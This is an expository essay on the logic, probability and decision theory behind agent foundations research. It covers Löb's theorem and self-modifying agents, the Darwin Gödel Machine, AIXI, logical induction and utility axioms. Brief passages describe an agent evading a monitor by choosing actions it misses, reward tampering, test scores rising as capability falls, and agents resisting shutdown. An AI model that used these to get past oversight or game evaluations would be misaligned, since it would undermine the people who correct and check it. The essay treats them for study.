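3. By examining the successor's code, the program can prove that the successor takes an action b only if T proves that b is safe. In symbols, Takes(b) → □Safe(b).
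4. What the program needs is Takes(b) → Safe(b). To get there, it has to go from □Safe(b) to Safe(b) for every action b.
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves □Safe(b) → Safe(b) only for actions that T already proves safe. The program would therefore have to establish the safety of each action separately, which step 2 ruled out.

A designer might try to supply the missing step by adding □P → P as an axiom for every sentence P, where □ means "provable in the enlarged theory." When P is 0 = 1, the axiom is □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem the enlarged theory proves 0 = 1. Everything follows from a contradiction, so the program can now prove that any action is safe, including opening every valve at once.

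This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes it using "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Step 2 reflects the Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, which requires that an agent be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do.

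A programmer could avoid the problem by adding an exception that allows any successor with the same theory and proof checker. This would be reasonable, since she trusts T herself. But the exception doesn't cover a successor with a faster checker or a stronger theory. To approve one of those, the program still needs a justification for treating whatever the new checker accepts as true, which returns it to step 4.

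### Partial solutions

One response is to let each agent build a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T plus axioms stating that whatever T proves is true. If T is sound, so is T₁, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent an agent that uses T₁ from approving a successor that uses T. Similarly, an agent that uses T₂ can approve one that uses T₁. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can therefore have a hundred generations of successors, but the last one cannot approve another. Logicians can extend this hierarchy past all the finite levels using infinite ordinals, which are numbers that come after all of 1, 2, 3 and so on. The chain of successors still ends, because any descending sequence of ordinals stops after finitely many steps.

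The successors also lose mathematical ability. In one well-known puzzle, Hercules cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster that grows new heads after each cut, and he always wins eventually. PA proves that he wins for each particular height of tree, but it does not prove the general statement that he wins for every height. That statement can be proved by adding axioms to PA which state that whatever PA proves is true.

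Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered an endless sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, ... (numbered separately from those above), in which each theory's axioms state that whatever the next one proves is true. In the simplest version, T₀ can convert any of its proofs into a proof in T₁ by raising all the numbers by one. Its axioms then imply that whatever T₀ itself proves is true, and Löb's theorem makes it inconsistent. To prevent this, they had Tₙ assume that the next theory's theorems are true only if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard theory of sets. T₀ can check this condition for any particular n but cannot prove it for all n, so it can no longer convert its proofs this way. The resulting sequence is consistent, and an agent can use it to approve successors forever. But T₀ also proves that some n does encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, which almost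 every mathematician believes is false, and nobody would want a powerful AI system to reason from axioms like these. Benja Fallenstein later found an endless descending sequence of theories that are all sound, and Soares lists it among MIRI's favoured partial solutions.

Their other approach, parametric polymorphism, adds a symbol κ to the theory, which stands for an unspecified whole number. A new axiom says that if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves a statement about κ, the statement also holds with κ − 1 in place of κ. Suppose the plant program has to keep the pressure below the limit for the next κ steps. The successor acts only when it has proved safety for κ steps, so the program can infer safety for κ − 1 steps. Adding the one step the program takes itself gives the required κ steps.

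The new theory is consistent for any value of κ. If κ is 0, the new axiom never applies, and if the theory has a model in which κ is n, it also has one in which κ is n + 1. A person outside the system can therefore make κ as large as she likes and conclude that the plant stays safe for that long. But it is unclear what κ should mean to the agent, and Fallenstein found that in one version the successors' theories still get weaker.

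Giving an agent too much trust in itself causes a different problem, which Yudkowsky named the procrastination paradox. An agent has to press a button eventually, but it doesn't matter when. Each day it may wait if it can prove that a later version of itself will press the button. Suppose it reasons in a theory that includes the principle that whatever the theory proves is true, and that is somehow still consistent. On Monday the agent reasons that on Tuesday it will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will press it. By that principle, the button gets pressed after Monday in either case, so the agent waits. It reasons the same way every day after that, so it never presses the button, and its conclusion is false every time. Soares describes a satisfactory theory as one that narrowly avoids both the Löbian obstacle and this kind of unsoundness.

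Fallenstein and Soares later studied agents with two parts, a suggester that proposes actions and a verifier that accepts or rejects them. They gave a toy scenario in which sound agents of this kind gain high confidence in similar agents. This shows that tiling is possible in at least one case, but it is far from a design for a real system.

### Tarski's theorem and probabilistic truth

To vouch for its own reasoning, an agent must be able to express "whatever I prove is true". For a single sentence P, it can use □P → P (if P is provable, then P is true). To cover all sentences at once, it needs a formula that means "sentence number x is true". Alfred Tarski proved that no such formula exists. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) gives the standard statement that the language of arithmetic has no formula True(x) such that, for every sentence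 φ with number ⌜φ⌝, True(⌜φ⌝) is true of the whole numbers exactly when φ is. If it had one, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence that means "I am not true", which would be true exactly when it was false.

In 2013 Paul Christiano and co-authors at MIRI tried replacing truth with probability. Their system assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about its own probabilities. They required that if the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the sentence "the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b". The system can therefore represent its own probabilities to any degree of precision short of exactness.

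A sentence G can mean "the probability of G is less than 1/2". If the system gave G a probability of 0.3, it would be certain that this probability was between 0.2 and 0.4, and therefore that G was true, which contradicts the 0.3. If it gave G a probability of 0.7, it would be certain that G was false, which is also a contradiction. A probability of exactly 1/2 avoids both contradictions. The system is certain that the probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and in any narrower range around 1/2, but it can't tell which side of 1/2 the probability falls on, so it can remain undecided about G.

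Christiano and his co-authors used a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a consistent assignment of this kind exists. The construction depends on model theory, because assigning probabilities to sentences amounts to defining a probability distribution over models. In some models, the number that stands for the probability of G is infinitesimally smaller than 1/2, so G is true, while in others G is false. This is possible only because first-order theories have nonstandard models. Helm recommended a whole course in model theory, and this is one of the clearest uses agent foundations researchers have found for it.

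However, the system didn't solve the problem of self-trust. Soares reports that it was unsound, and that Fallenstein showed how it falls into the procrastination paradox. The same line of research later led to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

### From the Gödel machine to the Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a system that would follow the proof rule in full. His Gödel machine has a built-in program that searches for proofs, and it can rewrite any part of its own code, including the proof searcher, once it has proved that the rewrite increases its expected reward. If its axioms are true, it never makes a rewrite that lowers its expected reward. But part of the value of a rewrite comes from the later rewrites it makes possible, and the main grounds for predicting that those will be good is that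 the machine will have proved them good. The Löbian obstacle therefore seems to apply to the Gödel machine too.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that, even without that obstacle, any system that accepts only proven improvements misses infinitely many real ones. A program can list all the changes that a fixed theory proves to be improvements by going through the theory's proofs. But the paper gives a simple measure of performance for which no program can list all the actual improvements, so the proven ones never include them all.

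*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does not require proof that a change to an AI system will help, arguing that such proof is impossible in practice. For example, a new testing tool might seem certain to improve a coding agent, but a tool meant for a different setup might confuse it. The paper's system changes its own code and then tests the result on programming tasks.

It starts with a single coding agent. The agent is a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round works as follows.

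1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be picked, and so are agents with fewer offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent takes the test. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

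Weak agents stay in the archive because a change that doesn't help now may make a later improvement possible. After 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. The changes included better editing tools and ways of handling long inputs. Zhang and colleagues found that the full system did better than a version in which the agent that wrote the changes did not itself improve, and better than one in which each agent built only on the most recent agent.

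These results show that useful self-modification doesn't require proof, but the kind of self-modification tested was limited. The system could not change the language model's weights, the rules for choosing parents or the way the archive works, and the experiments ran in a closed environment under human supervision. The system judged changes only by scores on programming tests, which are weak evidence of whether the new agent is safe.

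Moser and colleagues show how test scores can mislead over repeated updates. Suppose an agent faces ten tasks in a test with a time limit. The original agent can solve all ten but takes too long on each, so it scores 0. The next version solves one task quickly, solves eight slowly and fails one, so its score rises to 1 even though it can now solve only nine tasks. After five such updates, the agent solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five. Its score has risen with every update, but it can solve only half the tasks it could at the start. The example involves neither self-reference nor an agent that tries to cheat. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally retesting with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine would make this easier because it keeps older agents for comparison.

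### Recent theory of self-trust

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), the most direct recent continuation of the tiling work, replaces proofs with expected value. Under its definition, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version, given the chance. The same definition applies to trust between people and AI systems. A person can justifiably trust an AI system if she would have no reason to want its decisions changed. An AI system that trusts people in this sense has no reason to interfere when they try to correct it or shut it down.

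Demski and colleagues start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They try to show that such agents would trust themselves, which Armstrong did not do. Their agents use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were making its plans before receiving any observations.

In the simplest version, the agent starts by choosing a complete plan for what to do after every possible observation. Suppose that results depend only on the agent's outward behaviour, not on how it reaches its decisions. Then for any plan that involves self-modification, there is an equally good plan with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is correct but, as Demski and colleagues admit, unsatisfying. The original problem was trusting later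 decisions that the agent can't predict, and this agent never has to do that because it settles everything in one calculation.

In another version, the agent makes each choice separately, and the theorem assumes that these choices never work against one another. They could do so if, for example, an agent had to choose between a red and a green button twice, and forgot the first choice before making the second. Suppose it gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red. Demski and colleagues call the assumption behind the agent's trust in itself "bold and unjustifiable", and they present all of these results as sketches. Christiano's system is another reason for caution, because it used probabilities and still fell into the procrastination paradox.

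Other recent papers mostly extend the negative results. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a function that takes the number of a program and returns the number of the program it turns into. He allows any computable function that always gives an answer, so his impossibility results are very general but also cover systems that no developer would choose to build. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* takes a series of increasingly powerful AI models and matches each with a formal theory. By Löb's theorem, none of these theories can prove that everything it proves is true. This limit applies to real AI models only if their reasoning corresponds to proofs in such a theory, which nobody has shown.

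Moser and colleagues study automated gates, programs that decide whether to accept a proposed change. Rice's theorem implies that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. They prove that letting the gate use randomness doesn't help, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to exploit but doesn't remove its errors. They note that their theorems don't cover a gate that consults a human.

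### Does the obstacle still matter?

Unlike the plant program, a trained system such as a language model does not choose its actions by searching for proofs in a fixed theory, so there is no theory T for Löb's theorem to apply to. The developers who approve a new model also work outside any such theory, relying on tests, experiments and judgement. For them, the failures that Moser and colleagues describe, in which changes raise a score without improving the system, are a more immediate danger than any problem described in the tiling literature.

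The opposing argument concerns systems that change themselves many times with little human involvement. If each change independently has a 99.9 percent chance of preserving the system's goals, the chance that 1,000 changes all preserve them is about 37 percent. Testing is unlikely to give much more than 99.9 percent confidence about how a system will behave in situations nobody has tried. Formal proof is the best-known way to gain more confidence, but an agent that relies on it to approve its successors will run into the Löbian obstacle. Soares also argues that proofs are worth studying because they are the best available model of abstract reasoning about a more intelligent system.

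The numerical argument is sound, but it supports proof only if someone can state what to prove. Nobody can yet write "preserves the system's goals" as a formal property of billions of weights. This problem is more basic than the Löbian obstacle, and until it is solved, overcoming the obstacle would not make any current system safer. The obstacle is still a gap in the theory of how an agent could reason about itself, and people who want to work on that theory need to understand it.

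### Which parts of a logic course to take

Someone preparing for research on self-modifying systems needs most of a first course in mathematical logic and a little of a second. The essential topics are the language of first-order logic, formal proofs, models, soundness, and Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a first-order theory proves exactly the sentences that are true in all its models. The student then needs the coding of sentences and proofs as numbers, the diagonal lemma, and both incompleteness theorems. Many first courses end with the first incompleteness theorem, or state the second without proving the derivability conditions, so the syllabus is worth checking. Löb's theorem is often missing, but a student who knows the three derivability conditions can learn its proof in an afternoon.

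Provability logic and ordinals help with particular papers. Provability logic treats □ as an operator with its own rules and is useful for studying programs that reason about one another. Ordinals help explain why descending sequences of theories eventually end, and Soares recommends Torkel Franzén's article on transfinite progressions for this. Nonstandard models and the argument that produces them are enough model theory to start with. The rest of a model theory course, and most of advanced set theory, can wait until a research problem requires them.

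Someone who plans to work on program verification needs first-order logic and practice writing formal proofs, but can leave Löb's theorem for later. Training or testing AI models doesn't require a logic course.

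## Probability and information theory: reasoning with incomplete knowledge

Probability theory is the mathematics of uncertainty. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, uses probability to measure how much someone learns from a message or an observation. Safety researchers need both because they rarely have a proof that a system is safe, and a single test result is seldom conclusive. Theorists also use both to describe an ideal reasoner that could learn any pattern a program can produce. The theory assumes that this reasoner has unlimited computing power and exists outside the world it reasons about, and researchers in agent foundations have spent years trying to remove both assumptions.

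### Bayes' rule and the meaning of an alarm

The conditional probability P(A | B) is the probability of A given that B has happened. You get it by dividing the probability that both happen by the probability of B. Bayes' rule follows directly:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B)

P(A) is the prior, the probability you give A before seeing the evidence B, and P(A | B) is the posterior.

Suppose a monitor watches the actions of an AI agent, and 1 action in 1,000 is bad. The monitor flags 95 percent of bad actions and 2 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are bad, and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless actions. Only 95 of the 2,093 flagged actions are bad, so the probability that a flagged action is bad is about 4.5 percent. Many people would say 95 percent, because they confuse the probability that a bad action is flagged with the probability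 that a flagged action is bad.

The alarm is still strong evidence, since it makes a bad action about 45 times as likely as before. Odds make it easier to see how evidence combines. A bad action is 95/2 = 47.5 times as likely to set off the monitor as a harmless one, so an alarm changes the odds from 1:999 to 47.5:999. An alarm from a second monitor with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 47.5 again, raising the probability to 69 percent, if the monitors make their mistakes independently. Two monitors built from the same language model will probably misjudge the same actions, in which case the second alarm adds little evidence.

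The 95 percent figure also comes from tests on a set of bad actions. An agent trying to avoid detection would choose the kinds of action the monitor misses.

### Entropy and relative entropy

An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so an unlikely event carries more than a likely one. Entropy is the average information over all possible events, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the next word in a text is "yes" with probability 1/2, "no" with probability 1/4 and "maybe" with probability 1/4. The entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits.

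Relative entropy, also known as KL divergence, measures how far a model's probabilities, Q, are from the true probabilities, P. It is the average of log₂(P/Q), weighted by P. Suppose the true probabilities of "yes", "no" and "maybe" are ½, ¼ and ¼, and the model gives them ¼, ¼ and ½. The relative entropy is ½ × log₂ 2 + ¼ × log₂ 1 + ¼ × log₂ ½ = 0.25 bits. The order of P and Q matters. Relative entropy is infinite if the model gives probability zero to a word that sometimes occurs, but giving some probability to a word that never occurs adds only a finite amount.

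Developers train a language model to predict text by reducing its average log loss. The loss on each word is log₂(1/q), where q is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The average equals the entropy of the text plus the relative entropy, here 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 bits, and training can reduce only the relative entropy.

Developers often use relative entropy again when they train the model to maximize a reward. They subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the relative entropy between the new model and the original. This discourages the model from drifting into strange text that scores well only because the scoring system was not trained on anything like it.

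### Solomonoff induction

Bayes' rule needs a prior, and in 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed one meant to cover every pattern that a program can produce. Each program for a universal machine is a hypothesis about the data, with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024, the chance of producing it with ten coin flips. No complete program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1.

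The probability of a string of bits x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

A real calculation involves infinitely many programs, but three made-up ones are enough to illustrate an update.

| Program | Length | Starting weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: repeat 01 | 4 bits | 1/16 | 010101… |
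| B: repeat 011 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 011011… |
| C: print 0101, then 1s forever | 7 bits | 1/128 | 010111… |

Suppose the first two bits are 01. All three programs fit, and their weights are in the ratio 8:4:1. A and C predict 0 as the next bit and B predicts 1, so the probability of 0 is 9/13, or 69 percent. If the next bit is 0, B is ruled out. A and C both predict 1 for the fourth bit. If it is 1, both remain, and because A predicts 0 for the fifth bit and C predicts 1, the probability of 0 is 8/9. If the fifth bit is 1, only C remains, despite its small starting weight.

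*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives another common form of the prior. This form mixes probability distributions instead of single outputs, and the two forms agree up to a constant factor.

*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains why mixtures like this predict well. If a predictor starts with weight w, the mixture gives the data at least w times the probability that the predictor does. The mixture's total log loss is therefore at most log₂(1/w) bits greater than the predictor's. For a 100-bit program, the extra loss is at most 100 bits, however long the data are.

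No program can compute these predictions exactly, because that would require determining which programs will eventually print the data. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable substitute can learn every computable sequence either. For any computable predictor, we can write a program that runs the predictor at each step and prints whichever bit it assigns the lower probability. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Cantor's diagonal argument works the same way.

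The predictions also depend on the choice of machine. On a machine with a very short command for C's output, C would start with more weight than A. Defenders reply that changing the machine changes the length of the shortest program for any output by at most a constant. Sterkenburg objects that the constant can be as large as you like, so for any particular string the lengths on the two machines can differ by any amount.

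He also doubts that the method justifies Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. The proof that the method predicts well uses only the fact that every hypothesis gets some weight. You could number the hypotheses in any order, give number i a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), and prove the same kind of guarantee. This matters because researchers often cite Solomonoff induction to try to explain why neural networks do well on new inputs. Even if networks prefer simple functions, Solomonoff's theory doesn't prove that this preference causes their success.

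### AIXI

In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's prior with planning to define AIXI, an ideal agent. At each step t the agent takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r. It acts until a final step m. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a formula equivalent to this one:

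```
aₜ = argmax[aₜ] Σ[eₜ] … max[aₘ] Σ[eₘ] (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−length of p),
    over all programs p that output e₁…eₘ when given a₁…aₘ
```

The square brackets mark the variable that each maximum or sum covers. AIXI considers every program that would have produced its percepts so far in response to its actions, and gives shorter programs more weight. It calculates the total future reward for every possible course of events, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step. Then it takes the action with the highest weighted total.

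For example, suppose one step remains and two programs fit the history. The first has weight 1/16 and gives a reward of 1 for pressing a button and 0 for waiting. The second has weight 1/32 and gives 0 for pressing and 3 for waiting. Pressing scores 1/16 and waiting scores 3/32, so AIXI waits, even though pressing earns more under the more probable program.

AIXI is not computable, and it is harder to compute than any of the environments it considers. Its hypotheses therefore don't include environments that contain another AIXI.

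AIXI is also limited because it stands outside the world it models. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is running her mind. A real AI system runs on a computer that people, or the system's own actions, can alter or destroy. AIXI has no hypothesis in which an event in the environment changes the rule it uses to choose actions.

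Soares also points out that AIXI maximises a reward it receives as part of its percepts, while people usually care about the state of the world. An agent that can tamper with its reward signal could maximise its reward without doing anything useful.

### Universal agents that are part of their world

An obvious fix is to have the agent use a single Solomonoff prior to predict both its actions and its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter showed mathematically that this can fail in a very simple environment where each percept copies the previous action. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident of the copying rule. These sequences are not computable, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose one.

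They also found a partial remedy, which is to rescale Solomonoff's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1. Without rescaling, they can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop printing. With it, the agent learns any deterministic environment that keeps responding, whatever actions the agent takes. Whether this extends to environments with random events is an open question.

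Another approach uses reflective oracles, the idealised predictors whose existence follows from Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. A version of AIXI with such an oracle is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so it can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, though you can't tell when they have. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what the theory implies about a system that improves itself.

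*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to build a theory of agents that are uncertain about themselves. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, a condition called the grain of truth, the agent's predictions converge to the correct ones even while other agents are learning about that agent.

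The theory also gives such agents a reason to expect others to resemble them. Describing two similar agents takes a shorter program than describing two unrelated ones, so a prior that favours short programs favours universes with similar agents. An agent facing a copy of itself can then treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, and may cooperate where betrayal is the rational choice in standard game theory.

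These results depend on the strong assumption that all players use the same oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) reports that players with a grain of truth eventually come close to an equilibrium, but describes this assumption as hard to justify. Separately built AI systems would have no obvious reason to share an oracle.

*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) studies a more practical problem. It keeps the agent outside its world model, as in AIXI, but replaces the ideal predictor with a trained approximation. The agent plans with this approximation, and a planner tends to choose actions whose results the model overestimates.

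Suppose the model's relative entropy from the ideal predictor averages 0.01 bits per episode. If one environment makes up 1 in 1,000 training episodes, all of the error could be concentrated there, at 10 bits per episode. If the agent also enters the badly predicted situations ten times as often as the training policy did, the error could reach 100 bits. The factors of 1,000 and 10 need not multiply, because when nothing the agent has seen distinguishes the rare environment from the others, its rarity doesn't increase the error further.

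Suwandi proves that infinitely many computable environments can suffer errors of this order. If the training data contain no examples of an action, even a perfect training loss does not limit how wrong the model can be about it. Developers who rely on a model's average loss should also ask how often the agent will end up in situations that the training data barely cover.

### Logical uncertainty

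Solomonoff induction and AIXI deal with uncertainty about the environment. A reasoner can also be uncertain about the result of a calculation it has not had time to do. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, which anyone with enough time can check without observing anything new.

Standard probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty. If A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Any statement implies a mathematical truth, so if the digit really is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. A perfectly consistent reasoner must then be as certain of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

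An AI system constantly has to reason with incomplete knowledge when it predicts what a program or another AI system will do. It may have the complete source code but not enough time to run it.

### The logical induction criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 30 percent. The reasoner publishes new prices every day, while a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proven sentences.

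A trader is a program that takes the prices as input and outputs what to buy and sell. It is efficiently computable if its running time on day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay below a fixed amount. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

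Valuing the holdings takes some care, because many sentences are never proved or refuted. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if a market paid out only on proofs, its traders would be betting on provability. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value the holdings under every assignment of true and false that fits what the theorem prover has established so far. A share in P plus a share in "not P" is then always worth $1, even if neither is ever proved.

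The criterion requires the reasoner to learn patterns. If its price for "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 30 cents for large n, a trader could sell one share for each digit and make an average of about 20 cents per share. The reasoner can avoid endless losses only if its price approaches 10 cents, unless some efficient method predicts the digits better.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm exists that satisfies the criterion. They also prove that any reasoner that satisfies it has these properties, among others:

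- The price of every sentence settles down, and the final prices obey the laws of probability.
- If an efficient program generates a series of theorems, the reasoner learns to give each one a high price on the day it appears, even if its proof will take far longer to find.
- A sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes ends up with a price strictly between $0 and $1.
- For sentences that mean "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents", the price approaches 50 cents.

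*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) emphasises that these reasoners also trust their later beliefs. Roughly, if a reasoner supposes that it will later give a sentence a probability above 80 percent, it gives the sentence at least about 80 percent now. This holds only if the reasoner knows its later probabilities to limited precision, since exact knowledge would bring back the self-referential paradox. Löb's theorem prevents a consistent system from proving the corresponding statement about its own proofs, that whatever it proves is true. Logical induction does not solve the whole problem of self-modification, because trusting later beliefs does not amount to approving a successor's actions, and logical induction includes no method for choosing actions.

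The algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one large trader. Each has a limited budget, and traders later in the list get smaller shares. Every day, the algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader can make almost no profit. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because traders must respond continuously to prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently. Its guarantees apply only in the long run, so you could replace the probabilities it assigns on the first million days with arbitrary numbers and it would still satisfy the criterion.

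It is also impossible to compute in general how long the good behaviour takes to appear. Suppose a program could calculate, for any theorem, when its price would come within any chosen distance of $1 and stay there. The price of a sentence without a proof settles below $1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. You could then find out whether any given sentence has a proof by checking the deadlines and searching for a proof at the same time, which no program can do in general. Logical induction is therefore useful as a definition of good reasoning with limited time, but it offers little help to someone who needs a good probability by a particular date.

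### Are Bayesian methods simply correct?

Bayesians use probability to express degrees of belief, and they update those beliefs with Bayes' rule. Frequentists use it to describe how often something happens over many repetitions, and they judge a method by how often it leads to errors. In his 2013 course list, Helm called the Bayesian framework the correct one and described frequentist statistics as a set of ad hoc techniques that often fail without warning. In his view, they work only to the extent that they agree with Bayesian answers.

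The best argument for this position is that a person whose beliefs break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Frequentists can reply that those laws don't specify which prior to start from. According to Sterkenburg, the established view among Bayesians is also that rationality does not determine the prior.

An analyst who thinks that 1 action in 1,000 is bad would calculate that an alarm from the monitor has a 4.5 percent chance of being real. An analyst who thinks that 1 action in 10 is bad would calculate 84 percent, and both would be applying Bayes' rule correctly. A frequentist would report the detection rate and the false alarm rate, which don't depend on how common bad actions are. But an operator deciding whether to shut the agent down needs the probability that this particular alarm is real, so she has to estimate how common bad actions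 are.

Researchers today mix frequentist and Bayesian methods, often within one project. They may measure a monitor's error rates with frequentist methods and then use Bayes' rule to interpret an alarm. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make the training data as probable as possible, without any prior. Developers often add a penalty for large weights, and one common penalty has the same effect as a Bayesian prior that favours small weights. Reports of test results often include confidence intervals, which are a frequentist tool.

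Helm's verdict is too strong. Bayes' rule is a theorem, and ignoring base rates is a mistake, but the rule can't supply a prior that people will agree on. Logical uncertainty is another problem for his view, because no actual computer can be as consistent as the betting argument requires. A student should learn both approaches.

### Which parts of the courses to take

The essential topics in a first probability course are conditional probability, independence, Bayes' rule, random variables, expected value and variance. Students also need the common distributions and the law of large numbers, by which averages over many independent trials approach the expected value. For logical uncertainty, Soares recommends the first few chapters of E. T. Jaynes's textbook, which takes a strongly Bayesian view, and chapters 1, 5, 6 and 9 of William Feller's.

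From information theory, a student needs entropy, relative entropy and mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The link between probabilities and code lengths is also worth learning, because it explains the weights in Solomonoff induction. Most courses spend many weeks on sending messages over noisy channels, and that material can wait.

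Measure theory makes probability rigorous for infinite and continuous sets. It becomes necessary when a theorem concerns infinite sequences, each of which may have probability zero even though one of them must occur. Someone who wants to prove new results about Solomonoff induction, AIXI or the final prices of a logical inductor should take the course. But readers can get far without it. For example, Suwandi's paper uses a fixed number of steps and a finite set of percepts, so most of its probabilities are ordinary sums. People who train and test models can wait to learn measure theory until they need a paper that depends on it.

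## Decision theory and game theory: how agents choose and how they deal with one another

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it knows what it wants but is uncertain about the world. Game theory covers situations in which the result also depends on what other agents choose. A logical inductor assigns probabilities but has no method for choosing actions, and decision theory offers several. Many early predictions about advanced AI came from these two subjects, including the claim that a capable agent would maximise a utility function and would therefore resist being switched off.

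### Utility and the four axioms

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed four conditions on how an agent ranks lotteries, here called X, Y and Z:

- Completeness: the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, or Y at least as high as X.
- Transitivity: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
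- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z), for any p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and another mixture of them is worse than Y.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

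You can find an agent's utilities by asking how it compares gambles. Suppose a delivery robot prefers a parcel that arrives on time to one that arrives late, and a late parcel to a lost one. We can set the utility of "on time" to 1 and "lost" to 0. If the robot is indifferent between a parcel that is certain to be late and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of "on time" and a 30 percent chance of "lost", then "late" has a utility of 0.7. A route with an even chance of "on time" and "lost" has an expected utility of 0.5. A route with an 80 percent chance of "late" and a 20 percent chance of "lost" has an expected utility of 0.56, so the robot takes the second route.

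The theorem doesn't require the agent to calculate anything. *Utility Engineering* (2025) applies the same definitions to language models by asking them which outcomes they prefer and computing utilities from the answers. Soares reports that MIRI used the framework in all its research areas, although some people expected that reliable agents might eventually need a different one.

### Must capable agents maximise utility?

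Suppose an agent owns C and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader offers B in exchange for C and a penny, and the agent accepts. The trader then offers A for B and a penny, and finally C for A and a penny. The agent now owns C again but has lost three pennies, and it will accept the same trades as before. Economists call this a money pump.

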